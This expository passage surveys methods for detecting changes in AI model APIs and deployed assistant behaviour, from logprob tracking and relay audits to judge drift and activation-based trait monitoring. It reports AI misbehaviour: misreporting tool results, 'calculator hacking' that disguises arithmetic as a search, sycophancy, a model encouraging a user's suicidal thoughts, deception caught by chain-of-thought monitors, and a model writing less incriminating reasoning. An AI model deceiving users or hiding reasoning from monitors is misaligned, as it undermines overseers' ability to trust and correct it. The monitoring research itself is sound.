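*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a formal test. It uses maximum mean discrepancy and measures similarity by counting the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. For example, "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match in three positions out of four. If the model hasn't changed, responses from different days should match about as often as responses from the same day.

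This measure is crude, because one extra word at the start of a response shifts all the others out of position. But it needs little data. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it typically detected a change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. The test nearly always detected when one model was replaced with another, but it missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related Llama models.

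In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) from nine companies offering Meta's open Llama models. They compared each endpoint's responses with those of Meta's published weights at two common levels of numerical precision, and flagged the endpoint only if its responses differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31. The responses from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of the published weights as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

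A tester can apply the same method over time by using an endpoint's earlier responses as the reference sample. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up if the tester repeats the audit every hour.

The test also often misses subtle changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that its power stayed below 20 percent when a provider quantized a smaller model to 8 bits. Text classifiers they trained to distinguish quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

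Changes to a model are hard to detect largely because text doesn't show the probabilities that produced it. Suppose a model's chance of starting a response with "Yes" falls from 60 to 58 percent. A tester who can only count the responses that start with "Yes" needs to sample about 9,500 responses before the drop and another 9,500 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the tester can read the probability, a few responses may be enough.

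### Logprob tracking

Some APIs return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the tokens that the model considered most likely. In Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the test works as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, with the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this N times on each of two occasions.
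3. If a token appears in some lists but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's logprobs separately for each occasion.
5. Compute the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
6. Pool all the lists, split them at random many times, and find how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

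The statistic in step 5 is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|,

where n is the number of tokens and ā_i and b̄_i are the average logprobs of token i on the two occasions. If three tokens average −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30 at first and −0.55, −1.16 and −2.24 later, the differences are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, and S is about 0.047. If only 1 in 1,000 random splits gives a value that high, the p-value is 0.001 and the model or its serving software has probably changed.

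A single-letter prompt can reveal a change in, say, how a model answers medical questions, because quantization and most fine-tuning alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its probabilities on unrelated prompts too. Gao and colleagues had seen the same effect when they fine-tuned a model on code and detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. In the logprob experiments, longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

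Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change a test can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them. They rated each test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

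| Method | Prompts | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on a benchmark | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 passages to continue | 0.670 | $146 |

The methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The 95 percent confidence intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap considerably. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices, and the token counts imply one response to each prompt per hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten responses from each version, so collecting a new sample at that rate would take ten hours.

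Logprob tracking did best on very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions required deleting about one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required deleting half. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

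The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers, sending "x" every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because anyone can download the weights.

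Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes or how many real changes the monitor missed. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they couldn't share details, but one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The strict thresholds make random false alarms unlikely, but they also exclude the tiny changes that the method detected in the benchmark. The monitor also compared each day only with the day before, so it would miss a change that a provider introduced slowly enough.

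### Border inputs

Logprob tracking works only where providers return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23 percent) returned them. Anthropic's API did not offer logprobs when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced black-box border input tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the model's output text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied as the model's most likely first token. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, and at a low temperature this has a large effect on the output.

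Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The model gives each token i a score z_i, called a logit, and chooses it with probability

P_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied, so that each has a probability of 50 percent, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises to only 50.2 percent. At 0.01 it rises to 73 percent, and at 0.001 to 99.995 percent. If one token was already well ahead, however, the model chooses it almost every time at a low temperature, both before and after the update.

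The general result concerns a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how many responses a tester needs. For two tokens it reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) d² / T²,

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and d is a small change in the gap between their scores. With a tie, p(1 − p) is always 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls towards zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, which outweighs the division by T², and the ratio goes to zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 therefore makes each response to a border input about 10,000 times as informative about a very small change, but makes most other prompts nearly useless.

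Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. They probably occur because computers round the scores and the serving process adds slight random variation. B3IT finds them by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any prompt that gets different answers. It found at least one border input for between 73 and 78 percent of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard it searched. The search usually costs less than a cent.

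The simplest test compares the sets of tokens in the old and new samples and raises an alarm if any token appears in one but not the other. If the model originally produced both "A" and "B" but now produces only "A", the tie has probably broken. With 50 old responses, the test will almost never miss a broken tie. But with three new responses it often gives a false alarm, because an unbroken two-way tie produces the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 percent. Ten new responses would reduce this to 0.2 percent.

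In the experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how much the token shares had changed, averaged over five border inputs. With three new responses per input, this version of B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended TinyChange benchmark, and hourly monitoring cost $2.2 a year. The best competing text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

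Where both methods work, B3IT and logprob tracking differ little in cost if they send similar numbers of requests. B3IT's higher price covers a complete new sample of 15 responses every hour, while logprob tracking's $0.14 a year covers one request per hour. Ten logprob requests per hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance from the reference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two others may relate to another entry in the same changelog, but they occurred at other providers. One confirmed change out of eight is weak evidence about B3IT's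 accuracy, but the logprob field study had even less evidence.

### Fingerprints of whole endpoints

Border inputs are specific to a model, so a tester may have to find new ones after every change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every model. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests and converts the responses into embeddings, which together form a fingerprint of the endpoint. It then measures the energy distance between the old and new embeddings for each prompt:

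2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

Here X and X′ are random old responses, Y and Y′ are random new ones, and E‖X − Y‖ is the average distance between an old response and a new one. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. The monitor sums the results over all prompts and uses random splits to get a p-value. Every few hours it compares a new fingerprint with the original one and combines the p-values using e-values, so that repeated checks don't accumulate false alarms. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new reference.

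Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on their own endpoint by changing one thing at a time. It detected a different model family, a newer version, new serving software and quantization on the next fingerprint. It needed 18 hourly fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change caused exactly one alarm.

They also monitored several providers of the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. In December, the monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

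The Moonshot results are reassuring about false alarms, but one endpoint is not enough to estimate how often they occur. Since the monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same original, an unusual original would make all the later ones look different. Multiplying the e-values as if the comparisons were independent would then exaggerate the evidence of a change. Averaging them would avoid this problem but take longer to detect a real one.

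### Auditing resellers

Many customers buy access through relays, companies that resell other providers' models. A relay can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its responses matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) detect such substitutions by giving a model five prompts, each asking for an arbitrary choice from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have characteristic preferences, so how often a model picks each option helps to identify it. The auditor collects 1,000 responses to each prompt from a trusted source and 50 from the relay, then compares the two sets with a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences in counts.

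The auditor combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

T = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(1/2 − p_j)], with a combined p-value of 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

A single informative prompt can reveal a substitution even when the others show no evidence of a difference. Suppose the official model picks the number 7 in 60 percent of responses to one prompt and the relay's model picks it in 40 percent, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. If the other four prompts each have a p-value of 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.025, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

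Miao and colleagues tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they analysed in most detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to build a reusable reference. An auditor could also look for drift by using an endpoint's own earlier responses as the reference.

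The same experiments show that a failed audit is good evidence of a difference but weak evidence of fraud, because the correct model can easily fail an audit when its settings are changed harmlessly. The researchers kept the correct model but changed its instructions or sampling settings. After moderate changes, such as requiring answers in lowercase or in a particular data format, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99 percent of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of audits after minor changes, and passed every audit under some of the changes that the researchers classed as large.

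### Separating random variation from change

Even at temperature zero, most endpoints return slightly different results for identical requests. The main reason is the varying batch sizes described earlier, according to a 2025 analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025). The company also published replacement routines whose results don't depend on batch size. A provider can adopt these, but an outside tester has to treat the variation as noise.

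Random splitting does this by measuring how much the responses vary anyway. If logprobs normally fluctuate by 0.05, random splits of the pooled data will reflect that, and a difference of 0.01 will not count as unusual. This works only if the noise is similar on both occasions. Servers are busier at some hours than at others, so a sample from 3 a.m. may differ from one from 3 p.m. even if the provider has changed nothing. It is safer to spread each sample over a whole day, as the logprob field study did.

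Spacing out the requests also makes them more independent. Ten requests sent together may all reach the same machine and share its peculiarities, so they provide less information than ten independent ones. The test would then underestimate the normal variation and raise too many false alarms.

Hourly or daily testing also lets false alarms accumulate. To limit them, the logprob study set a very high threshold and Stability Monitor used e-values. B3IT's field study counted a shift only if it lasted four days. This excludes brief disturbances, but it delays every detection and misses any fault the provider fixes within that time.

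The line between noise and change is sometimes unclear. Parasail's new hardware altered the responses although the model was the same. The resulting alarm was useful to a researcher who needed reproducible results, but it would have been a false alarm for a customer who only wanted to know whether the company had substituted another model. When an endpoint triggers an alarm nearly every time, as DeepInfra's did, another alarm is weak evidence that anything important has happened.

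### What an alarm does not establish

None of these tests alone identifies the cause of a change. A shift in the logprobs after "x" could come from new weights, quantization, a hidden system prompt or a different graphics chip. Miao and colleagues can estimate which model a relay has substituted, but only from a list of models whose responses they already have.

The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming problems, the distance between the versions' responses explained only 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. No study here establishes how well a shift in the first token predicts a change in refusals, flattery or dangerous advice. These cheap tests are probably best used to decide when to run more expensive ones. If a regulator has certified a model's behaviour, for example, a detected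 shift would be a reason to repeat the certification tests. This is better than waiting for the provider to announce a change. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, and that they had failed to give the promised notice in both cases it could check.

A test can raise no alarm even when the API's behaviour has changed, because it covers only the prompts that the tester sends. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to affect all prompts, but a new filter that blocks questions about medicine would leave the response to a test prompt such as "x" unchanged, and a backdoor might do the same. Methods that check only the first token can also miss a change that makes responses shorter. A provider may serve different versions to different regions or groups of customers, so the tester's account may not get the version that most people use.

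A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model. This would be easy if the test sent the letter "x" every hour. Varying the prompts and sending them from several accounts makes evasion harder, but Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test based on responses can detect a change if the provider has tuned the new model to give the old answers to the tester's prompts.

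Some researchers suggest running models inside secure hardware that signs each response with a record of the weights and software that produced it. This would reveal any change in the recorded configuration, whatever the prompt. It would need the provider's cooperation and hardware that isn't yet deployed at commercial scale. It might also flag far too many changes, since the same researchers counted up to 223 configuration codes for a single model name in two months. Someone would still have to test the model's behaviour to find out which changes mattered.

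## Tracking behaviour in live traffic and inside the model

A company that runs an assistant can measure its behaviour in users' conversations, which cover far more situations than any set of test prompts. The drawback is that the mix of prompts changes too. If the company also has the model's weights, it can read the numbers the model computes while writing a response.

### From conversations to a time series

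The company draws a random sample of conversations from each day or week and removes details that identify users. A judge model then gives each response a behaviour score based on a written definition of a trait, such as flattery. The score is often just 1 if the trait is present and 0 if it is absent. The average score is the trait's rate for that period, and the series of rates can go into any of the detectors described earlier. The behavioural shift auditing test also uses such scores, but for responses to prompts the auditor has chosen.

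*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from four GPT-5 models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, and the judge was GPT-5 Thinking. Eleven of the categories covered harmful content, such as hate or harassment. Most of the others covered misleading behaviour, such as misreporting what a tool had returned. Such misreporting rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 responses when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, while false claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8.

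Measuring rare behaviour requires large samples. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses, or about 32 of the 700,000 conversations sampled over two weeks. With about 16 cases a week, chance alone would typically move the weekly rate by a quarter. A company that sampled 10,000 conversations a week would find no cases in most weeks.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is more common. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude in March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the results. A classifier then picked out the conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, according to the study as quoted by Willison (2026).

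OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy was 69 percent lower among free users and 75 percent lower among paying users with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o. The figures come from early A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users at the same time. OpenAI published neither the sample size nor the underlying rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error or tell how common sycophancy still was.

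Tool errors are easier to count, because software can log a failed call without a judge. The bank Nubank looks for them before release by running its customer service agents in simulated conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading them. But the simulation replaced many of the real tools with imitations, so live error counts are still necessary to detect faults in the bank's own systems.

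### When the users change and the model doesn't

Suppose an assistant refuses 22 percent of questions about computer security and 2 percent of everything else. If security questions rise from 5 to 15 percent of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 3 to 5 percent, even though the assistant responds to each kind of question as before.

| Situation | Security questions' share of traffic | Refusals of security questions | Other refusals | Overall rate | Overall rate at the old mix |
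|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 22% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| More security questions | 15% | 22% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| More security questions, weaker safeguard | 15% | 8.7% | 2% | 3% | 2.3% |

As with the thumbs-down rate, an unchanged total can hide a decline. In the bottom row, the assistant refuses security questions less than half as often as it used to.

The overall rate is R = Σ_k w_k r_k, where w_k is topic k's share of traffic and r_k is the refusal rate for that topic. If primes mark the new period, the change in the overall rate is

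R′ − R = Σ_k (w′_k − w_k) r_k + Σ_k w′_k (r′_k − r_k).

The sum of (w′_k − w_k) r_k over topics k is the effect of the new mix of topics, and the sum of w′_k (r′_k − r_k) is the effect of the assistant's new behaviour. In the bottom row these are +2 and −2 percentage points, so they cancel.

Real rates vary enough between topics for this to matter. In Anthropic's study, Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of conversations about relationships and 38 percent about spirituality. If spirituality's share of guidance conversations rose by 5 percentage points, replacing topics with a 5 percent rate, the overall rate would rise from 9 to about 10.7 percent even if Claude's behaviour stayed the same.

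*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had submitted as feedback for conversations that could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or decisions. The riskiest topics took up a growing share of the sample, but the rate of such conversations within those topics also rose, so the mix of topics can't explain the whole increase. The rise was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out, so model releases can't fully explain it either.

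Even the rise within topics doesn't prove that Claude's behaviour got worse. More of the users were vulnerable, and people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Measuring the rate from user feedback could also have inflated it. If 20 of every 1,000 feedback reports concern disempowerment and a better model halves the number of other reports, the disempowerment share rises from 2 to 3.9 percent, even though the number of disempowerment reports hasn't changed.

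### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to sort conversations by topic, using a classifier or clusters of embeddings, and compare each topic with its own past. This can also reveal problems that an overall rate hides. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in quality that affected one topic and that a cheap judge model missed. A stronger judge scored up to 30 percent of the responses. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the mild version of the drop, but one that gathered evidence for each topic separately did, with the same share of responses scored by the stronger judge.

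Reweighting each topic to its old share of traffic, as in the last column of the table, gives a single rate that is comparable over time. The rate is less precise when a topic has become rare. If security questions fell from 15 to 1 percent of traffic, a sample of 10,000 conversations would include only 100 of them, and each would count 15 times. The reweighted rate would be about as precise as one from 3,400 conversations with the old mix. Reweighting also can't correct for a new topic, or for a shift within a topic, such as from questions about fixing security flaws to questions about exploiting them.

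An A/B test avoids these problems because both versions receive the same mix of prompts, apart from chance differences. It works only for changes the company makes deliberately, though a company could keep a small share of users on the old version for longer as a comparison.

A company can also replay old prompts, which keeps the prompts constant, as in the API tests described earlier. Williams and colleagues took real conversations up to one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next response, and scored it with the same judge. Using real prompts also helps because models can often recognise artificial tests. A detector built from GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of responses from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

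Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast misbehaviour rates for three releases. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would stay the same did about as well on average, because many rates barely changed.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own prompts through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the source of the prompts were the same, any remaining difference from live traffic had to come mainly from the replay software. The software caused most of the largest errors, and without its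 effects no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. It is therefore better to compare the new model's replay with a replay through the old model than with live traffic.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Given one real and one simulated session, a detector at first mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

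OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 conversations before it released GPT-5.5. Researchers without access to private conversations can use public ones, though with weaker results. In 64 percent of comparisons, replaying 100,000 old conversations from the public dataset WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Companies should replay prompts regularly during a deployment, as well as when they release a model. In the study of ChatGPT traffic, the median variation in misbehaviour rates during a single deployment was larger than the median change from one release to the next, although the biggest changes came between releases. Some of the variation during deployments probably came from updates to system prompts, and some from users. Regular replays through the current system could help distinguish these causes.

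### Judges that change

The judge can drift too. If its provider replaces it with a new version, the behaviour scores may change even if the assistant doesn't. Freezing the judge's version prevents this until the provider retires it. The operator can detect a change by rescoring old responses with the current judge. Suppose the judge marked 5 percent of January's responses as flattering at the time, and now marks 7 percent of June's. If the current judge also marks 7 percent of January's responses, the change in the judge accounts for the whole rise.

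The graders in OpenAI's safety tests have changed, so Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's old results before comparing them with newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores directly with those in earlier reports, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Li turned rescoring into a continuous test. Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside 200 responses that people have already rated. After every five new responses, the current judge rescores one of the 200, and an e-process accumulates evidence that the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings has changed. A second e-process monitors the scores of new responses. If only the second e-process raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the assistant. If the first also raises an alarm, either before the second or soon after it, the rule attributes the change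 to the judge.

In one experiment, Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Rescoring old responses revealed the switch in all 60 runs on general assistant tasks, after a median of 498 new responses, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With only 50 old responses and one rescoring for every 20 new responses, the test detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each type of task.

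The monitor of new responses looked only for falling scores, so a lenient judge couldn't trigger an alarm. Li therefore also told the original judge to mark more strictly, which made the assistant appear to get worse. The rule correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant tasks and in every run on summaries, but it needed a long waiting period in which an alarm from the rescored responses could still overrule one from the new responses. A conventional significance test that checked the judge after every rescoring raised false alarms in 75 percent of streams with no change.

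The human ratings mainly show whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did. They are not strictly necessary for detecting a change in the judge. Because they never change, any shift in the average gap between the judge and the people must come from the judge.

### What a frozen judge can miss

A frozen judge can become less accurate when the conversations change. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this as judge drift too. Rescoring old responses won't reveal this loss of accuracy because the judge still scores those as well as before, so detecting it requires new human ratings of recent responses. *PromptOps* also points out that rewriting the judge's instructions to fix known mistakes can make it worse at cases it used to handle well.

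*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that collects such ratings every week for about 300 explanations of its recommendations. It oversamples explanations of newer items, where the judge is most likely to fail. The company retunes the judge when its agreement with the majority of raters falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This threshold allows for disagreement among the raters themselves.

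Rescoring also can't reveal misbehaviour that the judge has always missed. If the judge and the assistant were trained on similar data, both may fail to distinguish subtle flattery from ordinary politeness. An update could then make this flattery much more common without changing the judge's scores. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to judge other GPT-5 models, so their rates could be too low for any misbehaviour that the whole family fails to recognise. A judge from another developer may miss different things, but people still need to read some of the responses that neither judge flags.

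A judge can also miss a behaviour because nobody has defined it. Calculator hacking was not a known category when it appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour in replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

A monitor's ordinary errors can distort a trend. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1 percent of those from GPT-5 Thinking. On a separate test set, 81 percent of its flags were correct and it caught 84 percent of deceptive responses. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest responses, which roughly fits these figures, the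 true rates would be about 4.6 and 1.3 percent. Deception would then have fallen by 71 percent, while flags fell by 56 percent.

This calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well on both models, which may be less true of newer ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It did better in other alignment tests, so its behaviour has probably improved. But if the flags depended on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitor had less evidence.

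### Finding a trait inside the model

Someone with access to a model can also monitor its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Researchers have found that many traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, found such directions automatically from a written description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. The model generates one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

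v = ā_trait − ā_other.

To score a new response, the operator averages its activations and projects the average, a, onto this direction:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) in flattering responses and (1, 1) in others. The direction v is (3, 4), with length 5. The flattering average scores (4 × 3 + 5 × 4)/5, or 6.4, and the other average scores 1.4. A new response with activations of (2, 3) scores 3.6, which is 44 percent of the way from the other average to the flattering one. This calculation takes much less compute than running a judge model on the response, and the operator can track the scores over time like any other behaviour score.

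Chen, Lindsey and colleagues found directions for sycophancy, ethical alignment and a tendency to make up facts. According to a summary in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), these directions could be used to detect behaviour changes from fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues looked for a broader direction that measures how far a model is acting as its usual assistant character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer questions normally and while playing 275 roles, such as a poet or a ghost. They call the direction the Assistant Axis and calculate it by subtracting the average across the roles from the average for normal answers. A falling score along this axis means the model is moving away from its usual character, which researchers call persona drift.

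To measure persona drift, Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other AI models as the users. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted as a distressed user grew attached to it, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

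The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell along the axis, but only about 10 percent in how far that response had moved from the previous one. The models were therefore mostly reacting to what the user had just written rather than drifting further over time. A monitor of activations thus has the same problem as one that counts refusals. If more people discuss their emotional troubles, the average score will fall even if the model hasn't changed, so the operator still needs to compare conversations on similar topics.

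A low score is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a response is harmful. Lu and colleagues gave the models a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The models were more likely to give a harmful answer the further the role had moved them from their usual character, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon roles moved the models about equally far, yet the models gave more harmful answers when playing a demon.

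Studies of behaviour, which don't need activations, have found persona drift in other settings. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding-agent sessions. Some drifted substantially, and summarising the earlier part of a session to save space did not reliably restore their usual character. Lu and colleagues found that personas stayed stable in coding chats, but those chats were much shorter and used older models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

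### Access and model updates

A company can compute these scores for any model it runs, including an open-weight one. An API customer normally receives only text, and perhaps some logprobs, so an outside auditor would need the provider's help to compute them. The published evidence on the Assistant Axis comes from mid-sized open models without reasoning training, so it may not apply to the most capable systems.

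The operator has to find a direction again for each new model. Two models trained separately can represent flattery with entirely different activations, and if their layers differ in size, a direction from one can't be used on the other at all. The directions may still have similar meanings. Across the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, the main dimension that separated the roles arranged them in nearly the same way, with correlations above 0.92.

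A direction is more likely to keep its meaning after fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. When they pushed the base models' activations towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly or as having a supportive job, such as therapy. So the direction had some of the same meaning before and after a large amount of training, but this doesn't establish that a given score means the same thing in both versions.

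After an update, an operator can check whether the old baseline still holds by running old responses through both versions of the model and projecting the activations onto the old direction. The text is identical, so if the scores differ, the model's internal representation has changed and the baseline is no longer reliable. The operator should then find a new direction, rescore the old responses with it, and check the new scores against judgments of the text itself.

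## Detecting shifts in human feedback

Checking a judge model or an activation score eventually requires people to judge the text, and their judgments can drift too. In the earlier notation, this drift is a change in h_t(f | x, y), the distribution of people's reactions to a given response. An undetected shift can also affect the next model, because companies train on human feedback, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data for GPT-4o.

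### Four causes of a shift

Average feedback can change because different people give it, the same people judge differently, the instructions or interface change, or people see different responses.

Suppose heavy users approve of 90 percent of responses and other users approve of 60 percent. If heavy users' share of the votes grows from 30 to 60 percent, overall approval rises from 69 to 78 percent, though neither group's approval rate has changed. The company can correct for this as it would for a change in topics, by reweighting each group to its old share of the votes, which gives 69 percent again. This works only for groups that the company can identify.

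The same people may judge differently over time because they are tired, have learned something or have changed their values. Practice can also change their judgments, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures this effect by having people label the same texts before and after a long annotation job.

A rating interface might change, for example, by starting to show raters labels suggested by an AI model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares interfaces with and without such suggestions. Even a new way of checking raters' work can affect what they do. In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), people who knew that an AI would evaluate them produced more work, but of lower quality, and were more likely to use outside tools, including language models.

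Finally, the responses may change. This is a change in π_t, but it can look like a change in the raters, especially when they compare two responses. If a company compares its assistant with a stronger rival than before, the assistant will win fewer comparisons even if its responses and the raters' standards haven't changed.

### Preferences that vary with time

Most methods that learn from comparisons use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a to a prompt x a reward, r(x, a), which measures how much people like it. The probability that a person prefers a to another response a′ is

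P(a ≻ a′ | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. A response wins 73 percent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88 percent if it is higher by 2.

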